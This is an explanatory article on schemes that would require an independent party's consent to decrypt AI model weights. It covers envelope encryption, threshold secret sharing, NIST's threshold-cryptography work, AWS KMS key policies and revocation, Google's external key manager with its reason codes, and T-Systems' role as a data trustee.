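# Requiring an independent key-holder's consent to decrypt AI model weights, on the pattern of cloud key management

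## How encryption keys control who can read AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. They are stored as ordinary files, and anyone who can read these files can run the model or alter it by further training, with or without the developer's consent. Encryption makes the files unreadable without a key, which is small enough for someone else to keep. Businesses that use the cloud already store encrypted data in one place and leave the key with a key service, a system that holds keys and grants or refuses each request to use them. Could an independent party hold the key to an AI developer's model weights in the same way, so that the developer could not read them without that party's consent?

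RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on weights rather than training data or source code because of what a thief could do with them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, but many employees know it and the weights themselves may reveal it. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the stolen copy. RAND excluded models that developers had already published, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing, and a key-holder could not protect those models either.

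RAND was concerned with theft of the weights. An independent key-holder would also be a check on the developer, which can currently run its own model for any purpose at any time. This is harder to achieve with encryption, because the developer creates the weights.

### Envelope encryption

Model weights are too large to send back and forth to a key service for encryption and decryption. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) at 2 bytes each takes up 4 terabytes. Cloud providers avoid this problem with envelope encryption, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines as encrypting data with a data key and then encrypting the data key under another key. That second key, called the wrapping key, stays inside the key service.

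1. The developer's software generates a data key, a random string of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
2. The developer's own machines encrypt the 4 terabytes of weights with the data key.
3. The software sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under the wrapping key and sends back the result. The developer stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights.
4. The software erases the plain copy of the data key, and the developer erases the readable weights.
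5. When somebody later wants to use the model, their software sends the wrapped key to the key service and asks for it to be unwrapped. If the service's policy allows the request, it returns the plain data key, and the requester's machines decrypt the weights.

Writing D for the data key and K for the wrapping key, the stored material is:

encrypted weights = Encrypt(D, weights)

wrapped key = Encrypt(K, D)

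An attacker without the wrapping key K has no practical way to recover the data key D, and without D has no practical way to decrypt the weights, because either would require searching among 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Amazon's key management service generates D and wraps it with K in a single command, GenerateDataKey, which returns both the plain and wrapped copies. Its Decrypt command unwraps D.

The weights in this example are 125 billion times the size of the key. An independent key-holder would therefore need neither a data centre nor a copy of the model, and would never see the weights. Replacing the key-holder would also take little computation. As AWS points out, changing the wrapping key requires re-encrypting only the data keys, so the developer could leave the 4 terabytes of weights as they are.

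The fourth step is the weak point, because encryption can't force the developer to erase the readable weights. Training leaves those weights on the developer's machines, and any copy kept from that point can be read without a key. The fifth step has a similar gap, because it gives the requester the unencrypted data key. A scheme meant to bind the developer has to control where the weights first appear and where the data key goes. It could, for instance, release the key only to an enclave (a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read) that has proved what code it is running through attestation, a hardware-signed statement.

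Keys can be wrapped in more than one layer. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an example in which a data key encrypts the data, a second key wraps the data key, and the public half of a key pair wraps the second key. A reader has to undo the layers in reverse order, starting with the private half of the pair, and cannot decrypt the data if the key for any layer is missing.

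Encrypting the data key in two layers provides a simple form of joint consent. The developer wraps the data key under its own key, and the independent party wraps the result under a key that only it holds. To read the weights, the developer asks the independent party to remove the outer layer, then removes the inner one itself. Neither can recover the data key alone. Because the developer's layer is on the inside, the independent party returns the data key still encrypted and never learns it, so it could not read the weights even if it stole the files.

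### Separating roles and dividing a key

Control over encrypted data involves three jobs, which one organisation can do alone or several can share: administering the wrapping key, using it, and storing the encrypted files. The administrator writes the policy on who may use the key and can disable or delete it. A user of the key asks the key management service to unwrap data keys. If a developer does all three jobs, encryption protects it against outsiders but does not restrict what the developer can do. An independent key-holder would take over administration and leave use and storage with the developer. Administration matters most because an administrator who can rewrite the policy can usually add a new user to it. In Amazon's service, a policy attached to each key determines who can administer it.

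With public-key encryption, anyone can use a public key to wrap a data key, but only someone with the matching private key can unwrap it. A developer could therefore encrypt each new version of a model using the key-holder's public key without asking permission, and would need consent only to decrypt it. Because developers save a model's progress often during training, this would spare the key-holder many routine requests.

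Key services usually keep wrapping keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them without revealing them. AWS states that its wrapping keys never leave such modules unencrypted, so anyone who wants to use one has to send a request to the service. If an independent key-holder uses such a module, an employee who can approve requests cannot take the key, but can still approve a request that should be refused.

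Organisations use dual control, a rule that an action needs the approval of at least two parties. For example, Barker and Barker's draft suggests that an organisation might keep a wrapping key offline "in a safe with dual access control". The safe contains the whole key, but two people are needed to open it. Split knowledge goes further by dividing the key itself, so that no single person knows it and there is no whole key to steal.

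Cutting a key into pieces is a bad way to divide it. If eight people each hold 4 bytes of a 32-byte key, any seven of them together have to guess only 4 bytes, and a computer can quickly try all 4.3 billion or so possibilities. A better method for two people uses a random string as long as the key. If the key is 1011 and the random string is 0110, one person receives 0110 and the other receives 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011, but either share alone is random and gives no information about the key.

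### Threshold schemes

If a key is divided between two people and either loses their share, the key is lost and the weights can no longer be decrypted. A threshold ("k of n") scheme relaxes the need for every share by dividing the key among n parties so that any k of them can use it but fewer cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. When k is 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party's share is a point on that line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but one point does not, because a line through it could have any slope.

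A toy version works with whole numbers modulo 11, meaning that after each sum one keeps only the remainder on division by 11. Let the secret be 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

and hands out three points on it:

- f(1) = 12, which leaves 1, so the first holder receives (1, 1).
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 6, so the second holder receives (2, 6).
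- f(3) = 22, which leaves 0, so the third holder receives (3, 0).

If the first and second holders cooperate, they can see that the height rises from 1 at x = 1 to 6 at x = 2, so the slope is 5. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third holders find a slope of 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11, and stepping back twice from 6 gives 6 − 10 = −4, or 7. The first and third holders' points are two steps apart, so they have to divide the change in height, 0 − 1 = −1, by 2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Their slope is −1 × 6 = −6, or 5, and the secret is again 7.

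The first holder, acting alone, knows only that the line passes through (1, 1). Exactly one slope fits that point for each of the eleven possible secrets, so the holder can't rule out any of them, even with unlimited computing power. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key, and for a threshold of k they replace the line with a curve of degree k − 1.

Shamir's method protects a key in storage, but whoever combines the shares to use the key then has the whole key. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2018) describes how threshold cryptography avoids this. Each party computes with its own share, and a final step combines the partial results into the output, so the key never exists in one place. The paper notes that this is possible for AES, the standard cipher that Amazon's service uses to wrap data keys. For model weights,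 the parties could jointly unwrap a data key without any of them having the wrapping key. The unwrapped data key is still an ordinary key, so whoever receives it can read the weights.

### How many key-holders, and how independent

Relying on a single key-holder is a weakness under any cryptographic scheme. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, announcing the agency's plans for threshold cryptography in 2020, observed that individuals can become corrupt and also "get sick or go on vacation". Three kinds of failure matter for an organisation that holds a key to AI weights. Compulsion is a legal or political order that forces the holder to grant or refuse access against its own judgement. Capture is the loss of that independent judgement, for example because the holder depends on the developer for money or information. Unavailability means the holder cannot act on a legitimate request when it is made.

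If each of n holders can act with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them can act is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls enough holders to decrypt, with p now standing for the chance that any one of them is under the attacker's control. Suppose that each holder is available 99% of the time and has a 5% chance of compromise. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic, not measured rates.

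| Scheme | Enough holders available | Attacker controls enough holders | Developer holds one share and needs compromised partners for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 98.01% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.97% | 0.725% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.999% | 0.116% | 1.4% |

Requiring the consent of 2 of 3 key-holders, instead of 2 of 2, cuts the expected downtime from about seven days a year to less than three hours. It also nearly triples the chance of compromise, because an attacker now has three pairs of holders to choose from. Requiring 3 of 5 gives less downtime and a lower chance of compromise than 2 of 2, but involves finding five suitable organisations.

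The last column matters more when the purpose is to restrain the developer. An outside thief has to win over every holder needed to reach the threshold, but a developer with its own share needs one fewer. In a 2 of 3 scheme, it needs only the more pliable of two outsiders. The independent party can block decryption by itself in a 2 of 2 scheme, but under 2 of 3 the developer can turn to the other outsider after a refusal, and the two outsiders can unwrap the key without the developer. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) allows for rules other than a plain count of holders. One such rule could require the developer plus either of two outsiders, which would prevent the outsiders from unwrapping the key without the developer but still let the developer try the second outsider if the first refused.

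The risk of compromise grows over time in all of these arrangements. If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised per year and compromises last, then after ten years each holder has a 40% chance of having been compromised, and a 2 of 2 scheme has a 16% chance. As a partial remedy, Brandão and colleagues describe issuing new shares of the same secret at intervals and destroying the old ones. In the toy example, a new line 7 + 2x gives the holders 9, 0 and 2 in place of 1, 6 and 0, and combining an old share with a new one yields a wrong answer. This defeats a thief who collects shares slowly, but it does not help against a holder that has lost its independence, since that holder receives a new share too.

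The formula also assumes that holders fail independently, an assumption that is easy to violate. Three organisations in one country answer to the same courts and legislature, so a single order can compel all of them. Three that rely on one funder can lose their independence or their staff through one decision. If they all run the same software, one flaw can expose every share and one faulty update can take every holder offline. In the extreme case where the holders fail only together, a 2 of 3 scheme is available 99% of the time and has a 5% chance of compromise, the same as a single holder. Partial overlap also raises the risk. If there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises every holder, the total risk is at least 1%, four times the 0.25% that the formula gives for 2 of 2. Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security, and note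 that every additional share is another target. For a key to AI weights, having holders with different legal jurisdictions, funding and software probably matters more than having many holders.

### NIST's work on threshold standards in 2026

Shamir's method is old and simple, but joint computation with a divided key is much harder to get right, and NIST had no finished standard for it in 2026. The main publications listed on NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* page, updated in November 2026, are internal reports. The most recent is Brandão and Peralta's January 2026 call, which invites teams of cryptographers to submit threshold schemes with a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. NIST wants to gather reference material for public analysis and may base later recommendations on it. The scope includes decryption with AES and with ML-KEM, a NIST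 standard designed to withstand quantum computers, so it covers the operations a group of key-holders would need to unwrap data keys.

Brandão and Peralta originally asked for complete packages by 19 October 2026 and expected a first report in about 2027. Teams first had to present their plans, and NIST held three preview rounds for this during the year, with 26, 10 and 24 written plans. It put off confirming the package deadline until after the last round, which ended on 13 October. About two-thirds of the sixty plans concern digital signatures, and cryptocurrency firms are among the teams working on them. Two plans list threshold versions of AES. Joint decryption, the operation that matters for model weights, is getting much less of the effort.

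Brandão and Peralta require a proof that each scheme keeps the key secret even when some parties actively cheat. However, a submission may let one dishonest party abort the computation, provided its designers do not treat availability as critical. A key-holder with a veto is meant to be able to block decryption, but allowing aborts also means that sabotage can look like a technical fault. At the July previews, recorded on the page for NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the team behind the FaFROST signature scheme presented a way for honest parties to identify whoever caused a failure. They argued that without one, a single misbehaving participant can stall the process indefinitely. Cryptographers also found an attack that recovered the secret key from an earlier version of TALUS, another signature scheme from the same event, and in September its team changed the design to block the attack.

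## Amazon's key service: who may decrypt, and what revocation does not undo

While NIST works towards standards for divided keys, cloud customers rely on key services that a single company runs. Amazon's is the AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which many of its other services use to encrypt the data they store. Each customer writes the rules on who may use its keys, and KMS applies those rules to every request. An independent party could therefore use KMS to control access to a developer's model weights, although Amazon designed the service's safeguards for customers protecting their own data.

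### A request to decrypt

Suppose a server needs to load an encrypted model. It already has the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, so it sends the wrapped key to KMS in a Decrypt request.

1. The request travels over an encrypted connection to one of the service's web-facing machines, or hosts. As AWS explains, KMS identifies the sender with the same system as the rest of Amazon's cloud, Identity and Access Management (IAM). The sender is usually a role, an identity with set permissions that a person or program can take on.
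2. KMS checks whether that role may use the key. According to AWS's *Examining the key policy*, every key has exactly one key policy, which is the main control on access. If the key policy allows it, the administrators of the customer's account can also give permission through separate IAM policies. A third route is a grant, a permission attached to a single key.
3. If the role has permission, the host passes the wrapped data key to a hardware security module. Outside the modules, KMS stores wrapping keys only in encrypted form, so the module first decrypts the wrapping key. AWS describes how the module then combines it with a random value stored alongside the wrapped data key. The result is a key specific to that piece of data, which the module uses to unwrap the data key.
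4. The module returns the plain data key to the host, which sends it to the server. The server can now decrypt the weights.
5. KMS records the request in CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log.

A sample log entry in AWS's *Decrypt* records who made a request, when, and from which internet address, and identifies the key used. It also includes two labels, "Department: Engineering" and "Project: Alpha". Whoever encrypts the data can choose such labels, and a later request to decrypt it fails unless it repeats them. If a developer labelled each data key with a model's name and version, the key-holder could see which model each request concerned. The log omits the data key, so it doesn't help anyone read the weights. KMS also logs failed requests, which would let a key-holder notice someone trying to get around a refusal.

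However, the labels only identify the data, so a key-holder could not tell from the log whether a server went on to answer customers' questions, retrain the model or copy it. The key-holder would also have to arrange long-term storage for the log, because AWS keeps only the last 90 days of events in CloudTrail's standard event history.

No person reviews the request at any of these steps. A key-holder who writes a policy consents in advance to every request that fits it.

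### A policy with two roles

The following abridged key policy lets one role administer a key and another use it. The twelve-digit number identifies the customer's account, and the asterisks refer to the key the policy is attached to.

```
{
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/KeyAdmin"},
      "Action": ["kms:PutKeyPolicy", "kms:EnableKey", "kms:DisableKey",
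                 "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion", "kms:CancelKeyDeletion"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/ModelServer"},
      "Action": ["kms:GenerateDataKey", "kms:Decrypt"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

KeyAdmin can replace the policy and disable or delete the key, but KMS would refuse its request to decrypt. ModelServer can create and unwrap data keys but can't change who else may do so.

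This makes the key service a single control point for reading the data. A developer might have dozens of encrypted copies of a model on servers and in backups, in storage systems that each have their own access rules. A mistake in one of those rules would expose only an encrypted file. A server that doesn't already have the data key must get it from KMS to read any of the copies. If KeyAdmin removes ModelServer from the policy, that role can no longer unwrap the key for any copy.

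### The power to edit the policy

KeyAdmin can't decrypt anything under this policy, but it can give itself permission with one command, PutKeyPolicy, and unwrap the data key with the next. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can give themselves and others permissions that the policy does not contain. The log would show both commands, but KeyAdmin could already have the data key by the time anyone read it.

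Taking away PutKeyPolicy does not stop an administrator from changing who can decrypt if they keep the other powers in Amazon's default list. An administrator who can create grants can give out permission to decrypt without changing the policy. Where a customer's policies depend on tags or aliases (labels and alternative names for keys), anyone who can edit those can also change who has access. The default list also uses wildcards such as "Put*", so existing administrators can automatically use any new command Amazon adds that starts with the same word.

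Administrators of the account that owns the key may also be able to grant decryption access. When a customer creates a key programmatically and supplies no policy, KMS applies a one-statement default policy that gives the account full access and lets its administrators grant permissions through IAM. A developer's IT staff could then allow a colleague to decrypt the weights without editing the key policy. AWS has published a stricter version of the statement that prevents this, but it leaves full control with the account's root user, the owner's login.

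If a customer tried to freeze the policy by giving nobody the power to edit it, Amazon could still decide who gets control back, because AWS tells customers who have lost control of a key to contact its support staff to regain access.

Using separate accounts works better. According to AWS's *put-key-policy*, nobody can change a key's policy from a different AWS account. The independent party could create the key in its own account and name the developer's ModelServer role, in account 222222222222, as a user. Even the developer's most senior administrator could not rewrite the policy without access to the key-holder's account. AWS points out that keeping keys in the same account as the data makes it easier to delegate control to local administrators who know what access people need. Here, those administrators should not control the key, because they work for the developer the key-holder is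 meant to restrain.

The key-holder can still give itself permission to decrypt, although it would also need the wrapped data key and the encrypted weights, which the developer stores. Encrypting the data key in two layers, with the developer's on the inside, would prevent the key-holder from decrypting alone. A more serious weakness is that the developer decides which people and programs can act as ModelServer. The key-holder can limit decryption to that role, but it cannot tell from the role's name alone what software is using the role. The same power to edit policies matters in systems that serve AI models, where the policy may also specify which software can receive a key.

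### Approval by several people

Amazon has stricter rules for its own operators than KMS has for a customer's KeyAdmin. AWS's *Internal communication security* describes commands that a hardware module will carry out only if enough authorised operators have signed them. In its example, two operators sign a command, and the module checks both signatures and whether the pair satisfies the rule for that command. This is meant to prevent any single operator from altering the modules' critical protections. AWS also requires a quorum to change the list of trusted participants or the quorum rules themselves. So an operator, unlike KeyAdmin, can't rewrite the rules alone and then take advantage of the new ones.

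Campagna, Cohen and colleagues, from Amazon and several research institutions, produced a computer-checked proof that the protocol governing the service's top-level keys is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof is strong evidence for the design of this part of KMS, but it does not cover the policies that customers write.

The operators all answer to Amazon, so a quorum protects against one dishonest employee more than against a decision by the company. AWS adds some outside scrutiny by submitting every firmware change in the modules to a NIST-accredited laboratory. The quorum rules don't apply to a customer's ordinary decryption requests, which need no second person's agreement if the customer's policy allows them.

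Customers can get something similar for a few operations. AWS (2025) launched multi-party approval in June 2025 with its backup service. The customer appoints a team of approvers, who vote in an online portal before a protected backup can be shared with another account. In April 2026, AWS (2026) extended the feature to a service that manages keys for card payments. Customers can now require at least two people to approve a new root certificate, even if the person asking already has permission to import it. The root certificate determines which outside keys the service will trust.

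AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed seven supported operations in May 2026. None was a KMS command, so a customer could not use multi-party approval to require a second person's consent to decrypt or to edit a key policy. The list did include removing the approval team from a backup vault or from the payment service, so one person could not switch off the requirement there without approval.

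AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must happen immediately. A server restarting after a crash at night can't easily wait for several people to approve. Policy edits are a better fit, because they are rare and a few hours' delay would usually do little harm. If Amazon extended the feature to PutKeyPolicy, grants and the other routes to access, a customer could bring its own rules much closer to those for Amazon's operators.

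Amazon addressed two weaknesses of approval teams in early 2026. The administrator of a customer's login system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place. In February, AWS (2026) started to email each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes for their vote to count. The code doesn't prevent this if the administrator can read the approver's email. Teams can also stop responding as people leave or lose interest, so Amazon now lets customers run test approvals (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026).

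Amazon also rents out CloudHSM hardware modules, which customers run themselves. According to AWS's *quorum*, customers can require several administrators to approve actions such as creating users, changing passwords or altering the size of the quorum. KMS can use keys stored in these modules, but each such key still has a KMS policy, which can be edited without that quorum's approval. Amazon's external key store lets customers keep the key outside Amazon's cloud.

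### Disabling and deleting a key

An administrator who wants to stop all decryption can disable the wrapping key. New requests fail almost at once, and the administrator can reverse the decision by enabling the key again.

Deleting a key is permanent. AWS first requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), which can run up to a day longer than the customer chose. The key cannot be used during this period, but an administrator can cancel the deletion at any point before the period ends. Once the key is deleted, nobody can unwrap the data keys it encrypted, and any data that exists only in encrypted form is lost.

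Besides refusing consent, a key-holder that can delete the key can destroy a model that cost many millions of dollars to train. If the key were in the key-holder's account, the developer could not cancel the deletion and might have only a week to persuade the key-holder to cancel it or a court to order the cancellation. The key-holder could leave permission to delete out of its policy, but anyone who can edit the policy could restore it. Closing the account would also make its keys inaccessible.

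In 2026 Amazon added a policy condition that guards against accidents by blocking anyone from disabling or deleting a recently used key, with 365 days as the threshold in AWS's example. This is sensible for an ordinary business, but a key-holder for AI weights might need to disable a key because the developer is using it, and would have to edit the policy first.

AWS warns that with public-key encryption, people who have downloaded the public key can go on encrypting after the private key is gone, with no error message. A training run could then keep saving versions of the model that nobody can ever decrypt.

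Deleting a key may also leave copies behind. If a customer keeps its KMS keys in CloudHSM, backups of the hardware security modules can still contain a deleted key, so the customer has to find and delete those backups too.

### Data keys already in use

Disabling or deleting the wrapping key does not affect a data key that KMS has already unwrapped. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* illustrates this with an encrypted storage volume, a virtual disk that a customer can attach to a rented server.

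- When the customer creates the volume, KMS generates a data key, and the storage service keeps the wrapped copy with the volume.
- When the customer attaches the volume to a server, KMS unwraps the data key. Amazon's Nitro hardware, which handles the server's encryption, holds the plain copy for as long as the volume stays attached.
- The customer then disables the wrapping key. The server carries on reading and writing as before, because it needs only the data key.
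- When the customer detaches the volume, Amazon removes the data key from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the volume fails, and goes on failing until the customer makes the wrapping key usable again.

A revocation order can take a long time to have an effect. AWS notes that a volume can run for months or years without another call to KMS. The log would show no activity for the key during that time, so a key-holder could not conclude from the lack of entries that the developer had stopped using a model.

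If the volume held model weights, the developer could use the delay to keep access to them despite the revocation. Programs on the server can read the files unencrypted, so one of them could copy the weights to an unencrypted disk. That copy would stay readable without the key, even after a restart. A server that calls Decrypt directly could save the data key it receives and use it to open any copy of the same encrypted file, whatever later happened to the wrapping key.

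A key-holder therefore controls the next decryption but cannot recall a copy that someone has already decrypted. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't change this, since the old data key still decrypts the old files. Re-encrypting the weights under a new data key protects only the new files.

The key-holder can shorten the delay by requiring servers to decrypt the weights more often. If servers had to erase the data key and the weights every 24 hours and request the key again, a revocation at a random moment would take effect after 12 hours on average and 24 at most, as long as the developer could not tamper with the erasing software. But this would increase dependence on the key-holder, since any outage on its side that lasted more than a day would shut down every server running the model.

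## Keys held outside the cloud provider: Google's external key manager

Amazon normally stores its customers' encrypted data and runs the machines that hold the keys. Some customers, particularly in Europe, want a stronger separation, partly because American courts and agencies can order American companies to hand over data. Google, Amazon and Microsoft therefore offer services in which a key stays outside the provider's systems, and the provider must ask the outside system to use the key before reading stored data. These services are the closest commercial precedent for an independent key-holder for model weights. Google's is the most relevant because each request can include a reason, which the key-holder can accept or reject.

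### A request to an outside key

According to Google Cloud, its Cloud External Key Manager protects data with two layers of encryption. The inner layer uses a key that never leaves Google's own key service, and the outer layer uses a key that never leaves the outside key manager. Google stores the address of the outside key but never a copy of it. A developer who keeps encrypted weights in Google's cloud would therefore need both services to decrypt them before loading them onto a server.

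1. Google's storage service sends the wrapped data key to Google's key service and asks it to unwrap the key.
2. Google's systems attach a code giving the reason for the request, using a feature called Key Access Justifications.
3. Google's key service sends the wrapped data key and the code to the outside key manager, over the internet or a private network.
4. The outside key manager checks which Google account is asking and whether its policy accepts the code. If both are acceptable, it removes the outer layer and returns the result. Otherwise it refuses, and the weights stay encrypted.
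5. Google's key service removes the inner layer, and the storage service decrypts the weights.

The outside key manager records the reason for a request when it handles the request. Google can also log the reason, but only after the operation is complete, according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*. A key-holder that relied on Google's log would learn of a decryption too late to refuse it.

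Google's external key manager uses the two-layer form of joint consent, with Google holding the inner key. Google can't change the permissions or policy in the outside system, whereas Amazon's support staff can help a customer regain control of a key in Amazon's service. Either side can make the data permanently unreadable by destroying its part of the key. The customer can destroy Google's part, so an outside key-holder could not stop a developer from destroying its own model.

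It also matters who enforces the customer's policy. Google offers reason codes for keys inside its own key service too, but there Google enforces the policy on its own requests. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* describes a stricter arrangement in which only the outside key manager enforces the policy. This arrangement is available with some of Google's packages for customers with sovereignty requirements.

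### Reason codes and the policy that checks them

Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines about a dozen codes. The most important are below, with the effects that Google lists for refusing them.

| Code | When Google attaches it | Listed effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's account uses its own data | The service becomes unavailable |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's automated systems index, back up or reorganise data | The service becomes unavailable |
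| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google's staff debug or repair a system | The service is less reliable, and Google is less able to recover from outages |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google investigates security, fraud, abuse or breaches of its terms | None |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google responds to a legal demand | None |
| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | The request involves a service that does not fully support reason codes | None |
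| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason is available, perhaps because of a bug | None |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | A technical fault prevents Google from giving a more precise code | Higher risk of an outage |

A customer could accept only the first two codes. The service would usually keep running, but Google's staff could not decrypt stored data to make repairs or comply with a court order. One of Google's sample log entries shows this kind of policy.

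Two further codes mark requests that may not be what they seem. Google puts "MODIFIED" in front of the code for customer access if a Google administrator has reset the customer's main administrative account in the past seven days, or if Google staff have used emergency access on something in the same project. The key-holder can refuse these requests, which appear to come from the customer but might come from someone who has taken over its account.

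Google lists two companies, Fortanix and Thales, whose key managers support reason codes. Thales's *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* explains how an administrator chooses which Google accounts may use the key, whether they must give a reason, and which reasons to accept. Its sample policy accepts nine of the twelve codes, including the one for legal demands and both codes for a missing reason. The sample presumably just shows the format, but a customer who copied it would refuse few requests.

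With so few suppliers, key-holders that are independent of each other on paper could easily run the same software and share its flaws.

### Google writes the reason

When Google announced the feature, Valente (2019) wrote in *Key Access Justifications* that Google could not decrypt a customer's stored data without the customer's approval. Google does have to ask for approval, because the key is held outside its cloud. But to make an informed decision, the customer relies on a reason code that Google writes. Valente's assurance about the code was Google's commitment to keep the reasons and its own controls trustworthy.

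If Google attached the code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS to a search by its own staff, the outside key manager would approve it. Google could send the wrong code because of a mistake, a break-in or a deliberate decision. The key manager receives only an encrypted key, an account name and the code, so it has nothing else to check the code against. A customer could compare the key manager's log with its own records and notice a decryption that none of its programs had requested. An independent key-holder would need access to the customer's records to do the same.

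Even if Google reports its reasons honestly, the codes can be uninformative. Google Cloud can generate reliable reasons only if every service involved in a request fully supports them, including services that don't store the customer's encrypted data. The code CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING is a bigger problem, because it can stand for the customer's own access, an automated operation, a support request from the customer, or access by Google's staff to protect reliability. Google recommends accepting it to reduce the risk of an outage. A customer who refuses GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE but follows this advice could therefore give Google's staff access to its data whenever the system for generating codes has a fault.

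Google designed the codes to help customers restrain Google, but a key-holder for model weights would need to restrain the customer. If an AI developer stored its weights in Google's cloud, Google would attach CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS whatever the developer meant to do with them, so the key-holder would learn no more about the purpose from the code than from Amazon's log. The key-holder could ask for more specific codes, such as "safety testing" or "public release", but only the developer would know which one applied. If the developer ran its own cloud, as Google does for its Gemini models, the company the key-holder is supposed to check would also write the codes. It would have an interest in writing false ones, and the commercial pressure that keeps a cloud provider honest with its customers would be much weaker.

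The key-holder would make better decisions with evidence about the machine making the request. Thales's policies can already restrict some keys to particular projects, locations and named servers when the request comes from a Confidential VM, a rented virtual machine whose memory is encrypted while it runs. This limits where the data key goes, but does not by itself establish what the software there will do with the weights.

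Google's Key Access Justifications also governs only the decryption of stored data for use, so a key-holder who withdraws consent can't revoke data keys already in use.

### Response times and outages

Google's services wait 150 milliseconds for an answer from the external key manager. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* says the limit helps stop a slow key manager from causing failures in other services that depend on it. No human could read a request in that time, so only an automated policy can answer it.

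The time limit also restricts where the key-holder can be. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a key manager more than 15,000 kilometres away, as Sydney is from Frankfurt, could not answer in time even if the cable were perfectly straight and computing took no time. Google advises customers to keep the key close to the data. The limit makes it harder to divide a key among holders in different legal jurisdictions, especially if they have to exchange several messages to compute a joint answer.

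The 150-millisecond limit comes more from Google's existing product than from having an outside key-holder. A system built for model weights could allow much more time, because a server might load a model once and run it for days, whereas ordinary cloud services may need keys at any moment to read and write data. Waiting ten minutes for several distant key-holders would be a nuisance at start-up but would not affect users if other servers were already running the model.

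Dependence on the key-holder is harder to avoid. Google describes its product as "an explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and control over data. If the outside key manager goes down, Google's services may be unable to read or write the customer's data, much as if the customer had disabled the key. Google recommends at least two copies of the key manager, each with at least three machines, separate power supplies and a way to switch between them. The network between the two companies can also fail. One connection Google recommends has 99.9% availability, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. Another has 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes, but it uses connections in several regions, which may not suit customers who must keep everything in one region.

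Losing the key is worse than an outage, because Google can't recover the data without it. Google therefore recommends backing up the key in several places and setting a delay before any deletion takes effect. Each backup is another copy that someone could steal or a court could demand.

Google suggests introducing policy changes as slowly as security and convenience allow, so that an error doesn't reach every copy of the key manager at once. But a key-holder that had just discovered misuse would want its refusal to take effect immediately. Google also suggests that the key manager could first calculate how many recent requests a new policy would have rejected. An independent key-holder could use this preview to see whether a rule aimed at one use of a model would block other uses.

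### Third parties that hold the keys

In most of these arrangements, the customer runs the outside key manager or chooses a supplier. T-Systems, the IT subsidiary of the German telecommunications group Deutsche Telekom, has twice acted as a guardian between an American cloud provider and its customers. The first attempt, in 2015, was with Microsoft. According to Fortune (2021), T-Systems controlled new German data centres as a "data trustee". Microsoft could not access data without the customer's permission, and T-Systems supervised any access the customer allowed. The service cost more than Microsoft's standard cloud and received updates later.

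In September 2021, Google Cloud (2021) announced a partnership in which T-Systems would supervise a German cloud for businesses, public bodies and healthcare organisations. T-Systems keeps the encryption keys in a system outside Google and monitors Google's changes to the platform.

T-Systems works as the customer's contractor. Under an earlier version of the service, described in Google Cloud's *TSI-managed key operations*, T-Systems created and replaced keys at customers' request and aimed to respond within one business day. Customers could disable a key themselves through Google's website. If a customer asked for the copy of a key held by T-Systems to be destroyed, T-Systems confirmed the request and gave a date, and the customer could cancel until then. According to T-Systems' guide to leaving the current service, customers can end the arrangement by destroying their keys and deleting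 the project that contained them, after which T-Systems removes the connection to its key manager.

None of these terms gives T-Systems the right to refuse a customer's request on its merits. A bank that wants protection from Google doesn't need its key-holder to have that right, but an AI developer's key-holder would need it. There would also have to be a contract or law that stopped the developer from dismissing the key-holder after a refusal.

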